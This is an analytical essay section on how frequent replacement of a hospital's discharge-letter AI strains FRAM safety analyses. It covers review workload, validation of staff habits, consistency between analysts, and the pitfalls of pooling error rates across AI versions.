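Suppose a full analysis of a hospital's FRAM model takes three months, and the hospital replaces its AI every two months. The team can never finish analysing a version while it is still in use. An analysis that begins when version 1 arrives will finish a month after version 2 has replaced it. If the team then starts on version 2 at once, version 3 will arrive a month later, and the analysis will finish just as version 4 arrives.

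The team could instead review only the function the AI performs and the four functions directly downstream, which is 5 of 30. If the work is proportional to the number of functions, this takes one-sixth of three months, or about two weeks, and the analysis then stays current for about six weeks, until the next replacement.

At the neurosurgery team's rate of about five person-hours per function, collecting data would take 150 hours for the full model and 25 for the partial review. Checking 300 new letters at five minutes each would add another 25. Six such updates a year would take 300 hours, twice as long as collecting the data for the original model. A hospital that kept each version for a year would need only 50 hours annually, so how often it upgrades probably affects the workload more than any improvement in drafting diagrams would.

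Frequent replacement makes the criticism about scale more serious because the work recurs with each change and grows with the number of AI components. If three AIs performed separate functions and each changed every two months, the same kind of review would take 900 hours a year.

### When five functions are not enough

The partial review assumes that the effects of a new version stop at the four downstream functions. That is reasonable if the people who perform those functions absorb the difference, for example by continuing to correct the letters. But a doctor who finds the new letters more fluent may stop comparing them with the laboratory results, and errors the doctor used to catch will then reach the pharmacy and the patient's family practice. If each of the four functions feeds two others, with no overlap, the review grows to 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 functions. Another step at the same rate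 brings it to 29 of the 30.

The team therefore has to check whether the Outputs of the four functions have changed, and continue downstream wherever they have. It also has to check upstream functions, because precision depends on the receiving function and an Output can become less precise without changing. The hospital's written instructions for the AI may be precise for one version and ambiguous for the next, which would explain why the same instructions gave Yu and colleagues such different results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* likewise mentions standing instructions that nobody updates after a model upgrade.

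New couplings are harder to find because the old diagram has no lines for them. In October 2026, OpenAI gave developers a tool that lets an agent schedule its own follow-up tasks. If the hospital switched this on, an AI that used to wait for a doctor's request could start work by itself, perhaps sending a reminder to a patient whom the doctor had already called. The team would need to add a function for the reminders and find out who reads the replies.

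A background function may also start to vary. The number of doctors available to check letters might be steady for years, until managers decide that the new version needs less checking and start moving doctors to other work on busy days. Staffing would then become a foreground function, and the team would have to model how managers make that decision.

The team can find out with fairly little effort whether it needs a wider review. It could ask the people in the neighbouring functions what they now do differently, and follow a few letters from request to signature. If anyone describes a step that is missing from the diagram, reviewing five functions will not be enough.

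### What survives a replacement

Hollnagel writes that the couplings in an instantiation are "frozen" only as long as its conditions last. Evidence that validated the instantiation should therefore no longer count once those conditions change. The overtaking model's predictions did not reliably hold for a truck or in bad weather, and a new AI version could be just as large a change.

Expert knowledge may also go out of date. Hollnagel says that in a stable workplace, people's adjustments come to match each other, which makes everyday work effective. A FRAM interview largely records these settled habits. Suppose an AI component changes every two months. If staff get used to a new version in two weeks, an analyst has time to study the result before the next one arrives. If they need three months, their habits will never settle, and they may describe ways of working that suited a version they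 no longer use.

In a FRAM model, "to draft the discharge letter" is the same function whether a junior doctor, Opus 4 or Opus 5.5 performs it. The letter still requires the patient's test results, and the pharmacy still needs the letter. If only the performer changes, most of the functions and potential couplings should remain valid, but the ratings and instantiations need new evidence. This argument is weaker when the new version takes over additional work.

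An old model can also remain useful for discussion, as in the reflexive studies that Sujan and colleagues describe. A diagram from last spring can still show ward staff that the pharmacy waits for their letters, whichever AI drafts them. But Sujan and colleagues suggest that the model of blood-thinning drugs could also serve as a reference for investigating future incidents. An investigator who used an old model this way would need to know which AI version it described and which version was running on the day of the incident.

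Conventional work also changes. The fluoride varnish researchers thought further modelling was probably needed because dental services had changed after the pandemic. But every dentist knew about the pandemic, whereas a hosted AI can change several times a year without anyone on the ward noticing.

Frequent replacement of an AI component makes the validation criticism more serious, especially for the parts of the FRAM model that describe people. The hospital can save its 300 test cases and rerun them on each new version, but it cannot rerun two months of ward staff getting used to a version.

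### Telling disagreement from change

Two analysts who study the same ward three months apart may be studying different versions of the AI. If so, differences between their FRAM models would not show that they judged the same work differently. A test that asks analysts to repeat their analysis after a few weeks has the same problem unless the AI version stays fixed.

Once a model is retired, analysts cannot go back and check it. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models. A hospital can partly protect itself by saving the letters, so that a second analyst can rate the same Outputs years later, but that analyst could not try the old version on a new case.

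Partial reviews are another source of inconsistency. If a different analyst handles each of six updates, the model will gradually mix several people's ideas of what counts as a function or a late Output. Frequent change therefore makes the subjectivity criticism harder to test, and somewhat stronger unless one person keeps the model consistent.

### Updating models from operating data

Records from the work could reduce the need for repeated interviews. A hospital could store the AI's version and latest error rate as metadata in the Visualiser. *How to Use the Metadata Facility in FRAM* (Hill and Slater, 2024) explains this facility, which only provides a place for the data.

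Smith (2018) compares a FRAM model to a road map and the data from one case to a particular drive to work, with its own route and speed. Smith's "functional signature" records which functions are active at each moment and their Outputs. A team could compare signatures from before and after an AI update to see which couplings people had started or stopped using. Smith's example comes from an ice-management simulator, where researchers can record far more than a hospital usually does, so it offers only modest evidence that this would work on a ward.

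A more automatic approach links FRAM to a Bayesian network. *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS* (2017) describes an earlier version of this approach, which can repeatedly update the dependencies between functions. It also notes that the approach assumes all the variability in an upstream Output affects the downstream function. This assumption fails when, for example, a doctor corrects a poor letter.

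Automatic updating can also hide a sudden change. Suppose the old AI wrote 3 imprecise letters out of 300, and the new one has written 5 out of 100. A program that pools all the letters will report a rate of (3 + 5)/(300 + 100), or 2%, when the new version's observed rate is 5%. To avoid this, the program would have to restart the count, or give the old letters much less weight, whenever the version changed. But it would still update only the functions and couplings already in the model. If doctors had begun to phone the pharmacy about doubtful letters and nobody logged the calls, the hospital would have to learn about them by talking to staff.
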